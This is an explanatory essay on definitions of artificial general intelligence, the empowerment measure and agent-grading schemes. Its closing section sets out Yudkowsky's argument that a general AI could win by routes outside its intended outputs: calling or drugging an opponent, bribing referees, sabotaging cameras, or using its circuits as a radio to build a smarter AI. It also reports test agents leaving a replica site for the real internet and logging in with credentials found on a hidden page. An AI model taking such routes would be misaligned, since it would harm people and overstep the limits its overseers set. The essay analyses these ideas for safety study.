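# What "general" means in artificial general intelligence, and whether a general AI can act on the whole physical world

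## Agents, actions and the term AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a computer system with broad competence, unlike programs that do one kind of thing well. Researchers and companies disagree about what that competence must cover. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) still called the term "stubbornly amorphous", although AI companies together worth more than a trillion dollars say they are racing toward AGI.

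Part of the disagreement is about what such a system can do to the world outside the computer. A chatbot outputs only tokens, the short pieces of text that make up a language model's answer. But an engineer may read the answer, find in it a cheaper way to span a river, and build the bridge. This raises the question of whether the chatbot's options included the bridge or only words about a bridge. On one view, a general AI's real options are everything its outputs can cause, and so, in effect, the whole physical universe. Judging that claim requires separate terms for what a system outputs, what could follow from those outputs, and what the system can bring about by its own planning.

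### Outputs, policies and outcomes

An *agent* is anything that gives outputs in response to what it observes. Its *environment* is everything outside it that can affect it or that its outputs can affect. Strictly, that includes almost everything, because chains of cause and effect have no natural end. Anyone analysing an agent therefore has to choose a boundary. For a household thermostat, the boundary might enclose only the air in one room, or it might also include the boiler, the gas bill and the tenants.

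The *action space* is the set of outputs an agent can choose from at one step. A thermostat has two outputs, heating on and heating off. A chess program can choose any legal move, and there are twenty in the opening position. A text assistant chooses from its vocabulary, which usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. All three sets are finite and fixed in advance by the designers or the rules of the game.

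A *policy* is a rule that assigns an output to every possible history of observations. The number of policies grows much faster than the number of outputs. Suppose the thermostat can sense only "cold" or "warm" and runs for three steps. There are two histories after the first reading, four after the second and eight after the third, for a total of fourteen. A policy assigns on or off to each of them, so an action space of two gives 2^14 = 16,384 policies. With *m* outputs, *k* possible observations and *T* steps, the number of policies is *m* raised to the power (*k* + *k*² + … + *k*^*T*).

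The *reachable outcomes* are the states of the world that at least one policy open to the agent would bring about, whether or not the agent could find that policy. (Where chance is involved, "bring about" needs a threshold, say a probability of at least 0.9, and the set shrinks as the threshold rises.) The *attainable outcomes* are the reachable outcomes for which the agent can itself find and carry out a policy. An outcome can be reachable without being attainable. Suppose a chess program playing White has a forced mate in forty moves. The win is reachable, because some policy wins whatever Black does. But it is not attainable if the program cannot search deeply enough to find the winning moves and its rules of thumb do not lead it to them anyway.

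The gap is extreme for a thermostat. Switching a boiler on and off makes the radiators tick, and one of the thermostat's possible policies would, over a long enough run, tick out a workable bridge design in Morse code. A bridge is therefore a reachable outcome for the thermostat if the tenant knows Morse code and is very patient. A real tenant would treat the ticking as a fault, so the reachable set depends on how the people in the environment behave. Nobody would call the thermostat powerful on this account, because it runs one simple rule and cannot search for another.

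### Two readings of the claim

The claim that "a general AI's action space is the universe" is false if read literally. The text assistant picks each output from a finite list of tokens, and making it cleverer or giving it tools does not lengthen the list. With tools, a developer arranges for software to execute some of the tokens as commands, such as to send an email or run a program. The assistant still outputs tokens, but fewer people stand between a token and its effect.

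The sentence could be true or false if it is read as a claim about attainable outcomes. It would then mean that, for each of a very wide range of physical states, a general AI could find and carry out a sequence of outputs that produces that state. The AI may fail because no such sequence exists, for example because nobody reads the text or the result is physically impossible. It may also fail because a sequence exists but it cannot find it, as with the thermostat.

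The two failures need separate evidence. Words have led people to build bridges, but this shows only that bridges are reachable by text. A brilliant text assistant and a program that emits random tokens have the same action space and the same reachable outcomes if they have the same users and connections. The assistant is more powerful because it can attain more of those outcomes. An argument based on the power of language, or on the number of machines on the internet, is therefore perhaps half complete. It also needs evidence that the agent can pick the right outputs out of an enormous number of useless ones.

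An agent's *causal reach* is how wide and how consequential its attainable outcomes are. *Generality* is breadth of competence, and each definition of AGI has to specify what that breadth covers. It is not obvious that an agent with more of one has more of the other. The people who first used "general" with "intelligence" in computing had different kinds of breadth in mind.

### General intelligent action

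In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, printed in March 1976, Newell and Simon (1975) hypothesized that a "physical symbol system" "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Such a system is a machine that holds physical patterns called symbols, combines them into expressions, and runs processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. By "necessary" they meant that anything with general intelligence will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system, and by "sufficient" that people can organize any large enough system of this kind to show general intelligence. They proposed this as an empirical law and allowed that it might be false.

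They also defined "general" by the scope of human action: in any real situation, the system can behave in a way that suits its own ends and adapts to the demands of the environment, "within some limits of speed and complexity". This definition combines two standards, handling any real situation and matching the range of situations that people can handle. The two differ because people fail in plenty of real situations, but the clause about speed and complexity is vague enough to obscure this. Much of the later argument over AGI comes from writers who kept only one of the standards.

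One reason to insist on breadth comes from Newell and Simon, who held that we measure a system's intelligence by its ability to achieve stated ends despite the variations and difficulties of its task environment. A narrow task obscures the need for intelligence, because a programmer can foresee every variation. A thermostat, for example, needs no intelligence because its maker has already decided how it should respond to cold and warmth. Newell and Simon thought the need becomes clear when we try to make computers into agents, "capable of handling on their own the full contingencies of the natural world".

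Their account of symbols is also relevant to the chatbot and the bridge. They wrote that an expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. Symbols therefore give a machine access to things as well as to other symbols. The short definition leaves open whether the effect can come through other people, as it does with a text assistant.

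### The term "artificial general intelligence"

According to Wang's online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, last updated February 2026), most AI researchers turned to domain-specific problems and special-purpose solutions in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because they had come to see how hard the original goal was.

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about war from outside AI research. It was work from the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology, according to its abstract. Gubrud asked whether rival states could keep an armed peace once they had machines that build copies of themselves from molecules, and he treated AI as a second way that peace could become unstable. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as a system that rivals or surpasses the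 human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge, and can be used in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence. It need not resemble a brain or be conscious.

The last condition is the most important, because Gubrud was concerned with replacing human brains in jobs such as running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane, analysing intelligence and planning a battle. His system is general in the roles it can fill. He argued that people, rather than materials or technology, limit the scale of industrial production and military operations, because people tire, make mistakes and resist orders. Without them, a state would have a war machine that it could order into action "without delay or resistance".

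This generality brings causal reach almost automatically, because the roles on his list already come with mines, factories and aircraft. A system that fills one of these roles gains the use of its equipment, but only if somebody installs the system there. In Gubrud's scenario governments do this, and the danger doesn't require an AI with aims of its own. He also doubted that machines would ever be at the human level, since AI would probably be "only roughly anthropomorphic" and would bypass human equivalence. If that forecast is right, the list of human roles shows what the system can replace but leaves open what else it can do.

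The AI researchers who made the term common did not know of this paper. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the alternatives less. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI", which implied that everyone else's systems were weak. Philosophers also already used that phrase for a thesis, associated with John Searle, about whether a system that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. The new term also recalled the *g* factor, the general ability that psychologists believe IQ tests measure. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's earlier use some years later, when somebody pointed it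 out.

Goertzel conceded that the word "general" was problematic, since every real system has limits and does better on some kinds of problems than others. He treated generality as a matter of degree. That is sensible, but it sets no threshold for calling a system general, and many later disputes are about where to put one.

In the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) described AGI "loosely speaking" as AI that has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created. They contrasted this with "narrow AI", meaning programs for specific tasks such as playing chess, diagnosing diseases or driving cars.

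Goertzel and Pennachin did not want to use human beings as the measure. Other researchers were holding workshops on "Human-Level Intelligence", but Goertzel and Pennachin objected that human competence varies so much between tasks that the phrase is very hard to apply to a system built differently from humans. This is a reasonable objection, because a chess program plays far above any human level, and a text assistant may be better than people at law and worse at counting, so no single level describes how either compares with people. A standard of "varied problems in varied contexts" avoids the comparison with humans but is vague, since nearly any program handles some variety.

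One way to make the idea more precise was to base it on learning. Voss's *Essentials of general intelligence* (2002), an essay that also became a chapter of the book, separated a system's complexity from its adaptivity. Complexity ranges from trivial systems, such as thermostats and molluscs, to autonomous flight control systems and humans. Adaptivity ranges from rigid and domain-specific to flexible and general-purpose. A system can be complex without being adaptive, as a flight controller may be if it can do nothing but fly. Voss wrote that highly adaptive systems "can potentially learn to achieve any possible goal", but with a large loss of efficiency.

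This is the closest of these early statements to the claim about the universe, because "any possible goal" refers to outcomes and places no limit on them. But the word "potentially" weakens the claim. Pei Wang and Goertzel made the same qualification in 2007, in a passage that Wang quotes. They wrote that an AGI need not be able to solve every kind of problem, but has the *potential* to solve any problem in any domain, "given proper experience". An agent that needs training to attain an outcome cannot attain it today, and for some outcomes the right training may be unobtainable or may take longer than the problem allows.

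Wang now distinguishes four readings of the "G". In the first, an AGI can solve all problems. He says that critics attribute this goal to the field but that no researcher in it has proposed it. In the second, an AGI can solve all the problems that humans can solve. In the third, it can solve all computable problems, which fits AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which no computer can run. In the fourth, it can *try* any problem it can represent, which fits NARS, Wang's own reasoning system. This last reading is more modest because of how Wang views intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2006), he wanted general-purpose systems that adapt to their environment while short of both knowledge and resources. All four readings define generality by the problems a system can solve or try. They don't cover what happens in the world once the system has an answer, and a correct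 answer has no physical effect unless someone or something acts on it.

### What the breadth could be over

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Legg and Hutter thought that many of these, suitably interpreted, meant the same thing: intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with an environment, concerns success at some goal, and depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They based their own definition on these features: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They had also expressed this definition as a formula.

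The synthesis leaves out much of the variety in the collected definitions. The psychologist Lewis Terman's definition, "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", mentions neither goals nor an environment, and Edwin Boring defines intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. The collection also includes Newell and Simon's definition, but only from "in any real situation" onward. It omits the preceding words about the scope of human action, so a definition that used people as its measure reads like one about environments alone. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that it is difficult to argue that any one definition is objectively correct.

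The collection supports at least four candidates for what the breadth is over. In Legg and Hutter's own entry, it is *environments*. For Hassan Masum and colleagues it is *tasks* ("doing well at a broad range of tasks"), and most later writers who take this line mean the tasks that people do. For Voss it is *learning*, "the ability to learn anything". Legg and Hutter regard learning as already implicit in success across environments, since an agent that could not learn would not succeed in many of them. But an agent with the answers built in might succeed as widely without learning much. Bennett (2025) still lists human-level performance across tasks, the researcher François Chollet's measure of how well a system acquires new skills, and Legg and Hutter's environments as separate positions, though he traces Chollet's back to Legg and Hutter's.

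The remaining candidate is *effects on the world*. The Encyclopaedia Britannica entry counts changing the environment, or finding a new one, as ways of adapting to it. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The full ability also needs hands, money, time and other people's cooperation. A skilled engineer locked in a cell still has the computational part, but she can't build bridges. Conversely, a simple controller that operates a dam's sluice gates can flood a valley, though it can do nothing else.

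## Measuring how much an agent can change

The number of different outputs an agent can produce does not measure its power. The dam controller may have only two outputs, open and close, while a text assistant with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 100,000^1000 = 10^5000 different 1,000-token messages. Counting outputs would make the assistant far more powerful than the controller, but it would also make a program that emits random tokens as powerful as the assistant.

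Counting outputs is misleading because many outputs have the same effect. Nearly all of the 10^5000 messages are gibberish, and a reader would respond to any of the gibberish ones by closing the window. Many of the sensible ones give the same advice in different words. The count also leaves out chance, since the same message may persuade a reader on Monday and not on Tuesday. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, raised both problems and proposed a measure that avoids them. They started from the board game Othello, where players try to keep up their "mobility", the number of moves open to them. They wanted a similar quantity for any agent, whether a bacterium, a chimpanzee or a robot, and called it *empowerment*.

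### Empowerment as channel capacity

The measure comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. In that theory, a telephone line is a channel, which carries a signal from a sender to a receiver, possibly garbled. Klyubin and his colleagues modelled the world as a channel. The agent sends a sequence of actions, and the signal received is the reading of the agent's own sensors some steps later. Suppose the agent picks one of eight action sequences, and somebody who sees only the later reading can always work out which one. Then three bits have passed through the world, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of eight options. If the reading is the same whatever the agent does, no information has passed through.

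In symbols, with *A* for a sequence of *n* actions and *S* for the sensor reading after the last of them:

empowerment = max over *p*(*A*) of [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)]

The entropy *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about the reading for someone who does not know what the agent did. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among 1,024 equally likely options has 10 bits, and a certain outcome has 0. *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once that person learns the actions. The difference between the two is the *mutual information*, which measures how much the actions reveal about the reading. This depends on *p*(*A*), the distribution of how often the agent uses each sequence, so the definition uses the distribution that makes the mutual information largest. That maximum is the *channel capacity*, the most information the channel can carry.

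When every sequence has one certain result, *H*(*S* | *A*) is zero. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction to the subject also titled *Empowerment*, show that empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable readings the agent can bring about.

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a 2005 companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, gives the example of an agent on an endless grid that can move to one of the four neighbouring cells or stay put at each step. In five steps it has 5^5 = 3,125 possible action sequences, but many end in the same cell. The agent can reach only 61 different cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits. A box that the agent cannot move blocks some routes and slightly lowers its empowerment when it is nearby. A box that it can push raises its empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can then reach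 about 221 combinations of its own position and the box's.

### A message and its reader

The same calculation works for the text assistant. Suppose an engineer reads the assistant's message and must then either approve or reject a bridge design, and the assistant later learns which he did. He follows the assistant's recommendation nine times out of ten, whether it is to approve or reject.

The assistant still has 10^5000 messages, which is about 16,610 bits of choice, but the only distinction that matters here is whether a message recommends approval or rejection. Gibberish adds nothing, because it leaves the engineer to make up his own mind. If the assistant recommends approval half the time and rejection half the time, an outsider who has not seen the message has 1 bit of uncertainty about the decision. An outsider who has seen it still has about 0.47 bits, because the engineer decides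 against the recommendation one time in ten. The capacity is the difference, about 0.53 bits.

If the engineer follows the message only 60% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.97 bits and the capacity falls to about 0.03 bits, roughly an eighteenth of what it was when the engineer mostly obeyed. At 50%, the message makes no difference and the capacity is zero. If a reader can instead do any of 1,024 things and reliably does whichever one the message requests, the capacity is 10 bits, with the same vocabulary and message length. The capacity depends on how many things the reader can do and how reliably the reader follows the message. Adding more possible messages doesn't increase it once there are enough to name every option.

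A contrary engineer, who follows the message only 10% of the time, also gives 0.53 bits. An assistant that knew his character would recommend the opposite of what it wanted. The result doesn't depend on whether the assistant knows this, because the formula takes the maximum over every way of choosing actions, including ways the agent would never discover. Salge and colleagues state that the calculation treats the agent as free to act, whatever strategy it actually follows. The program that emits random tokens therefore has the same empowerment as the brilliant assistant, provided they have the same engineer. Empowerment removes duplicates and noise from the count, but it still counts every reachable outcome, including those the agent wouldn't know how to attain.

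Klyubin and his colleagues fixed the whole action sequence in advance, which suits a simple agent on a grid better than it suits a conversation. An assistant can ask the engineer what worries him and base its next message on his answer. Researchers call the version that allows such responses "closed-loop" empowerment. It can be higher than the original because the agent can adapt its later actions to what it has seen, and it is the natural version for any agent whose policy responds to its observations.

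*Active Inference* (2026) also distinguishes objective empowerment, which uses the true effects of actions, from subjective empowerment, which uses the agent's beliefs about them. It separately distinguishes potential from actual empowerment, using a football example from Daniel Polani, one of the measure's inventors. A player with the ball can send it almost anywhere, so his potential empowerment is high. In front of an open goal he wants to score, which leaves him one sensible option, so his actual empowerment is lower. An agent that always takes the single best action has zero actual empowerment, however large the action's effects, because actions that never vary carry no information.

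### A button, a screen and an unseen result

If an agent can only press or leave alone a button that launches a nuclear missile, it has two possible outcomes, so its empowerment is 1 bit. The grid agent has more empowerment from a single step (log₂ 5, about 2.3 bits). Empowerment measures how many results the agent can tell apart, and its formula has no term for how much each result matters.

A decorative screen has the opposite problem. If an agent controls a million pixels on a lobby wall, each black or white, and has a camera pointed at the wall, its empowerment is a million bits, even though the pattern makes no difference to anyone's life. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) consider a robot whose task is to maximize a person's empowerment. They prove that it can prefer an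 interface with unlimited control over details that serve none of the person's goals to one that would let the person attain every goal they might hold.

Ruiz-Serra and his colleagues compare empowerment with a measure from Heitzig and Potham that starts from goals. For each goal *g* on a list, take the probability *C*(*g*) that the person would attain it if they tried. Raise each probability to a power *ζ* of at least 1, add up the results and take the base-2 logarithm:

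individual power = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^*ζ*

With *ζ* = 2, four goals that the person would certainly attain give log₂ 4 = 2. Four goals with an even chance each give log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0, the same as one certain goal, so the exponent gives more weight to reliability. The probabilities come from a model of how the person would actually pursue each goal, without assuming optimal behavior, so the formula measures *attainable* outcomes. Heitzig and Potham devised it for people, but the formula doesn't require a person. Applied to software agents, it would distinguish the brilliant assistant from the random one.

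Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that enough individual power guarantees a certain amount of empowerment, since a person who can attain many different goals must be able to make many different things happen. But empowerment doesn't guarantee any individual power. If someone secretly rewired a control panel so that every button reliably produced the wrong result, the buttons would still determine the results perfectly and the information would be unchanged, but a user who trusted the labels would never get what they wanted. In simulations of random one-step environments, the measures agreed on the best state only about half the time, even though the researchers had excluded both the useless-detail problem and the swapped-wires problem.

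The goal-based measure deals with the decorative screen, as long as no goal on the list concerns the patterns it displays. It deals less well with the launch button, because Heitzig and Potham's axioms require it to ignore the labels of the goals, so starting a war and opening a window count as one goal each, with equal weight. Somebody also has to write the list. Measuring how *consequential* an agent's reach is requires a judgement about what matters, which neither formula provides.

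The original definition of empowerment also deliberately excludes effects that the agent never observes. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who can see that you are able to make a particular neuron in your brain fire. If you never perceive the result, directly or indirectly, it does not count towards your empowerment. Similarly, in the grid world, if the agent's sensor cannot register the pushable box, the agent's empowerment stays at 5.93 bits everywhere, although it pushes the box exactly as before. The researchers chose this definition because they wanted a quantity that an animal or a robot could estimate from its own experience, without what they called a "god's eye view" of the world.

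Measuring empowerment at the agent's own sensors is a bad way to judge what an AI could do to the world. A text assistant that advises an engineer on a bridge has no empowerment over the bridge if the conversation ends before he starts the design, even if he does exactly what it recommended. An outside observer could record the state of the world instead, but would have to decide which features to record, how finely, and how long after the action. Recording the bridge's position to the millimetre instead of the metre adds about ten bits for each direction in which an agent could shift it, without giving the agent any more power in the ordinary sense. A figure in bits therefore means very little without the time horizon and resolution used. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) accordingly states both, and treats empowerment as a property of the whole interface between agent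 and environment.

### Estimates for language-model agents

On a small grid, a researcher can list every action and its result. This is impractical for an agent that browses the web, where two pages with different text may describe the same situation. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) presents EELMA, a method for approximating empowerment from records of what such agents do. EELMA first turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings are close together. It then trains a neural network to score how well the present observation predicts a later one, with and without knowledge of the agent's action. The estimate is the average gain from knowing the action.

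Song and colleagues estimate *effective* empowerment, the information that flows under the agent's actual behaviour. This is the "actual" quantity in the football example, and it has the same problem with agents that never vary their actions. In practice, they work around this by giving the agents many different goals. Unlike the 2005 definition, theirs applies to the underlying state of the environment, although they have to estimate it from observations. In two text games where they could also compute the correct values directly, the estimates ranked situations similarly, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94.

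Better agents tended to have more effective empowerment. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting, it fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in a grid game and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They also tested four models on WebArena, a benchmark of replica websites. In three of its four areas, empowerment and task reward had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The models, which include GPT-4o and o3, are now old, so the results are better evidence about the measure than about what current agents can do.

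The failures are at least as informative, because the problem of the decorative screen occurred in them without being designed into the tests. The model Qwen did badly at the Reddit tasks but had fairly high empowerment. In 40% of its attempts it had left the replica site for the real internet, where its clicks led to many different pages unrelated to the task. In a customer-service test set in a shop, where every model failed nearly all the tasks, the smaller models had higher empowerment than the larger one. They invented tool commands, and each one produced a different error message. Their actions did determine what happened next, but only by changing which error they saw.

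One experiment suggests that the measure could be used for monitoring. Song and colleagues altered a shop's administration site so that an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in before it could do its tasks. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, did this in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, against −0.094 for invalid ones. True mutual information cannot be negative, so the minus sign reflects error in the approximation. The measure identified the moment when the agent gained access to much more of the site, although nobody had specified what a password was.

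Song and colleagues acknowledge that their metric does not capture indirect influence over what other agents believe and decide. This is a large gap when measuring what a text assistant can do to the world, since nearly all of its influence is of that kind. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) includes a person in its model, but measures the person's control rather than the assistant's. In its set-up, a coding assistant suggests some code, and the programmer accepts it, rejects it or finishes. Neither approach measures how much an assistant changes the world through the people who read its output.

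### Grades of efficacy

A coarser method is to grade agents by judgement. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades AI agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. *Autonomy* is the capacity to act without outside direction. *Efficacy* is the ability to perceive and causally affect the environment. *Goal complexity* runs from having no goal, through breaking a goal into subgoals, to generating new goals without limit. *Generality* is the ability to operate effectively across different roles, contexts and tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel intend these profiles to help regulators match safeguards to the kind of agent.

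Efficacy combines two judgements. One is how much impact the agent has within its environment. An *observation-only* agent can change nothing. *Constrained* impact (the level that their definitions call "minor") is typically local and temporary. *Intermediate* impact is substantial and lasting, and *comprehensive* impact approaches full control. The other judgement is about the type of environment. In a *simulated* environment the agent works within controlled boundaries and somebody can often reset the system. In a *mediated* environment it can affect the outside world only through people who interpret its output, decide and act. In a *physical* environment it handles material things directly, and the results may be irreversible. Together these give the efficacy grade:

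| Environment | Observation only | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's approach handles the hard cases differently from empowerment because it considers how much an environment matters to human life and well-being. An agent that masters a video game gets at most E.3, however many moves it has. The launch button is harder to classify, because an agent with one devastating action fits two of their definitions. They define constrained impact as having few actions *or* actions with limited effects, and intermediate impact as having many actions *or* more powerful ones.

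The type of environment is also a rough stand-in for its importance. A thermostat acts on a boiler without human help, so if it counts as an agent, its impact is constrained and physical, which makes it E.3. That places it above ChatGPT-3.5, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade E.2, although the chatbot advised millions of people. Software that acts online is also hard to place in the matrix. One of their examples is a financial adviser that executes trades worth millions instead of recommending them. It needs no human intermediary, handles no tangible objects, and operates in a market that nobody can reset. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the grades as rules of thumb and say that the weights of the three environments may need adjusting for particular uses. That seems right, so a difference of one grade is weak evidence that one agent has more reach than another.

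The preprint also suggests that empowerment could be used to measure the levels of impact numerically, but it misdescribes its source. A footnote attributes to Klyubin and colleagues an impact variable, *η*, with values between 0 and 1. It then classes impact as constrained below 0.33, intermediate from 0.33 to 0.67, and comprehensive above 0.67. Their 2005 paper contains no such variable or scale. It gives empowerment in bits, with no fixed upper limit, and its experiments produced values such as 4.322 bits.

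The levels of impact are better left as verbal judgements than defined by these thresholds on a scale from 0 to 1. Dividing an agent's empowerment by the most information its outputs could carry would give such a scale, but it would measure the share of the agent's output capacity that has an effect, rather than its impact. The launch button and a light switch would both score 1, because each carries 1 bit out of a possible 1. The text assistant whose reader reliably does any of 1,024 things carries 10 bits out of about 16,610, so it would score about 0.0006, at the very bottom of "constrained".

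*Nature* published a version of the work in August 2026. Its abstract, as reproduced in The Living Library (an online collection of writing on governance), keeps the four dimensions and the idea of agent profiles. The grades and footnote discussed here come from the April 2025 preprint.

### Generality on a separate scale

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade generality without any reference to impact or type of environment:

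| Grade | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain |
| G.1 | One specific task, such as a single game, with no transfer even to closely related ones |
| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks, such as board games |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different cognitive abilities |
| G.4 | The majority of human cognitive task domains |
| G.5 | The entire suite of human cognitive tasks, across all domains |

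Generality here means the range of tasks an agent can do, and from G.4 upwards the standard is human performance. Because the tasks are cognitive, an agent can reach the top of the scale without moving anything. A fully general system that can act only inside a simulation is still G.5, with an efficacy of E.3 at most. Some other definitions of AGI use an agent's reach as the criterion.

The four systems that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile show that a system with higher efficacy can be less general. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, ranks lowest on both scales, with E.1 and G.1. A Waymo self-driving car has the highest efficacy, E.4, because it moves a heavy vehicle through traffic, but its generality is only G.2 because it can only drive. ChatGPT-3.5 is more general, at G.3, but its efficacy is E.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools is also G.3, but its efficacy is E.3, largely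 because it can operate a computer as well as talk. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that the same model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings, and that putting a model into a service with hundreds of millions of users sharply raises its efficacy.

None of the four has comprehensive impact, but the matrix allows for it in a mediated environment, at E.4, the same grade as the self-driving car. A system in that cell would have no body and no direct access to machines. It would approach full control of its environment only through people who read what it wrote and acted on it.

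## The argument that a general AI can act through anything

An AI that controlled its surroundings only through people who read its output would have to find words that lead them to act, and predict the effects of their actions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who researches and writes about the dangers of advanced AI, has argued that a general AI could do this, and that people could not list in advance all the ways it might. He developed the argument from 2015 onwards in short articles on Arbital, a website for explanatory writing, though no single article contains all of it.

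### Two games of Go

In the article *general intelligence*, Yudkowsky contrasts a logical game of Go with an actual one. A logical game consists only of the rules and the positions that follow from them, and only legal moves affect its result. When a program plays a person in an actual game, the final position has many other causes. Some are on the program's side, such as its algorithm, the computers it runs on and the people who set them up. Others are on the person's side, including professional pride, the prize money, the car that brought the player to the match, how well the player slept, and everything that could have interrupted that sleep but didn't.

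Changing any of these causes might change who wins. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could not use them because it worked in only one *domain*, the AI term for a class of problems such as Go, driving or face recognition. Waking Lee with a prank phone call the night before a game might have helped AlphaGo, but it had no information about telephones or people and no way to learn about them. Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently capable general AI with the same goal could learn about them. It might work out that it has a human opponent, that tired humans play worse, that a ringing phone wakes people, and that some internet services can place calls.

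Such a plan needs every link. For example, an AI that understands phones but not sleep has no reason to call. If a plan has six independent links and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time, the whole plan works about 53% of the time (0.9^6). If the agent's success rate on each link is only 50%, the plan works less than 2% of the time. Moderate improvement in every domain can therefore greatly increase what an agent is able to do, while an agent that is brilliant in five of the six domains and ignorant of the other still can't carry out this plan.

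However, the example combines two differences between AlphaGo and the imagined AI. The imagined AI knows more, and it can also send something to an internet service. AlphaGo could output only moves, and that would still have been true if it had fully understood sleep.

In Arbital's *Real-world domain*, Yudkowsky distinguishes a domain that contains all of reality, where all such options count, from domains that are merely realistic. A self-driving car has to cope with burst tyres, imperfect sensors and deer on the road, but it does so only by steering, accelerating and braking. If the driving software instead ran a hedge fund and paid a person to drive the car, its domain would have to be all of reality to include those options.

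People plan across domains all the time. In an example from Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, someone plays a chess move to win a game, wins the tournament, rents a car with the prize money, and drives to the supermarket for milk. Yudkowsky calls an agent *consequentialist* if it chooses an action because it predicts the action will lead to an outcome it prefers. A chess program that searches ahead is already consequentialist about the board, and a general AI would start to be consequentialist about the real world.

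### The four premises

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A real outcome has causes in many domains.
2. Any output that a person reads or a machine executes enters that web of causes.
3. A general intelligence can learn the domains that link its outputs to an outcome.
4. So the agent's options extend as far as it can model and cause things, and are not restricted to the outputs its designers had in mind.

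The last statement is the conclusion. It depends on a claim about what outputs can reach (1 and 2) and a claim about what the agent can find (3). Yudkowsky states the mechanism more formally in Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*. The agent models P(*Y* | *X*), the probability of an outcome *Y* given an action or policy *X*, and selects an *X* that makes *Y* likely. The strategies to worry about are those within the range of *X* that the agent can effectively search, so the argument is about attainable outcomes.

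The argument implies that a general AI's options extend only as far as the AI can model and cause things, and for some general AIs that may not be far. Yudkowsky insists that general intelligence is not the same as human-level intelligence. He thinks a mind could learn far more widely than a chimpanzee and still be weaker than a person. Such an AI would be general but might lose every negotiation, perhaps because it lacks the special abilities that people evolved for throwing stones and outwitting each other.

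### Rich domains

Yudkowsky introduced the notion of a *rich domain* to explain why a designer who tried to list and block every route from an AI's outputs to a harmful outcome would miss some. A domain is rich, relative to human intelligence, to the extent that its strategies are too numerous and too irregularly arranged for people to find all the best ones, and its known rules do not let people rule out a given event. Logical tic-tac-toe is not rich at all, because players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, and anyone who knows the basic strategy can force a draw. Logical chess is far too large for a person to search, but its rules still exclude many events, such as a player gaining a second king.

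A real chess game can be won in many more ways. In Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, Yudkowsky lists several. A player could choose a move especially likely to fool this opponent, offer to lose future games in exchange for winning this one, bribe the referees, drug or shoot the opponent, switch pieces while nobody is looking, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. In the most extreme example, a program uses badly designed circuits as a radio, connects to a nearby wireless network and builds a smarter AI there, which rearranges the universe to look as if the program had won.

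These options need very different outputs. A program that can only make legal moves can pick one that will fool a particular opponent. It needs a way to send words before it can offer a bribe, and something like a hand before it can switch the pieces. The radio needs neither, but it needs suitable circuits and an agent that can discover how to use them. The list therefore supports the claim that real games have many more ways to win than logical games, but it doesn't show that any one player has all of them.

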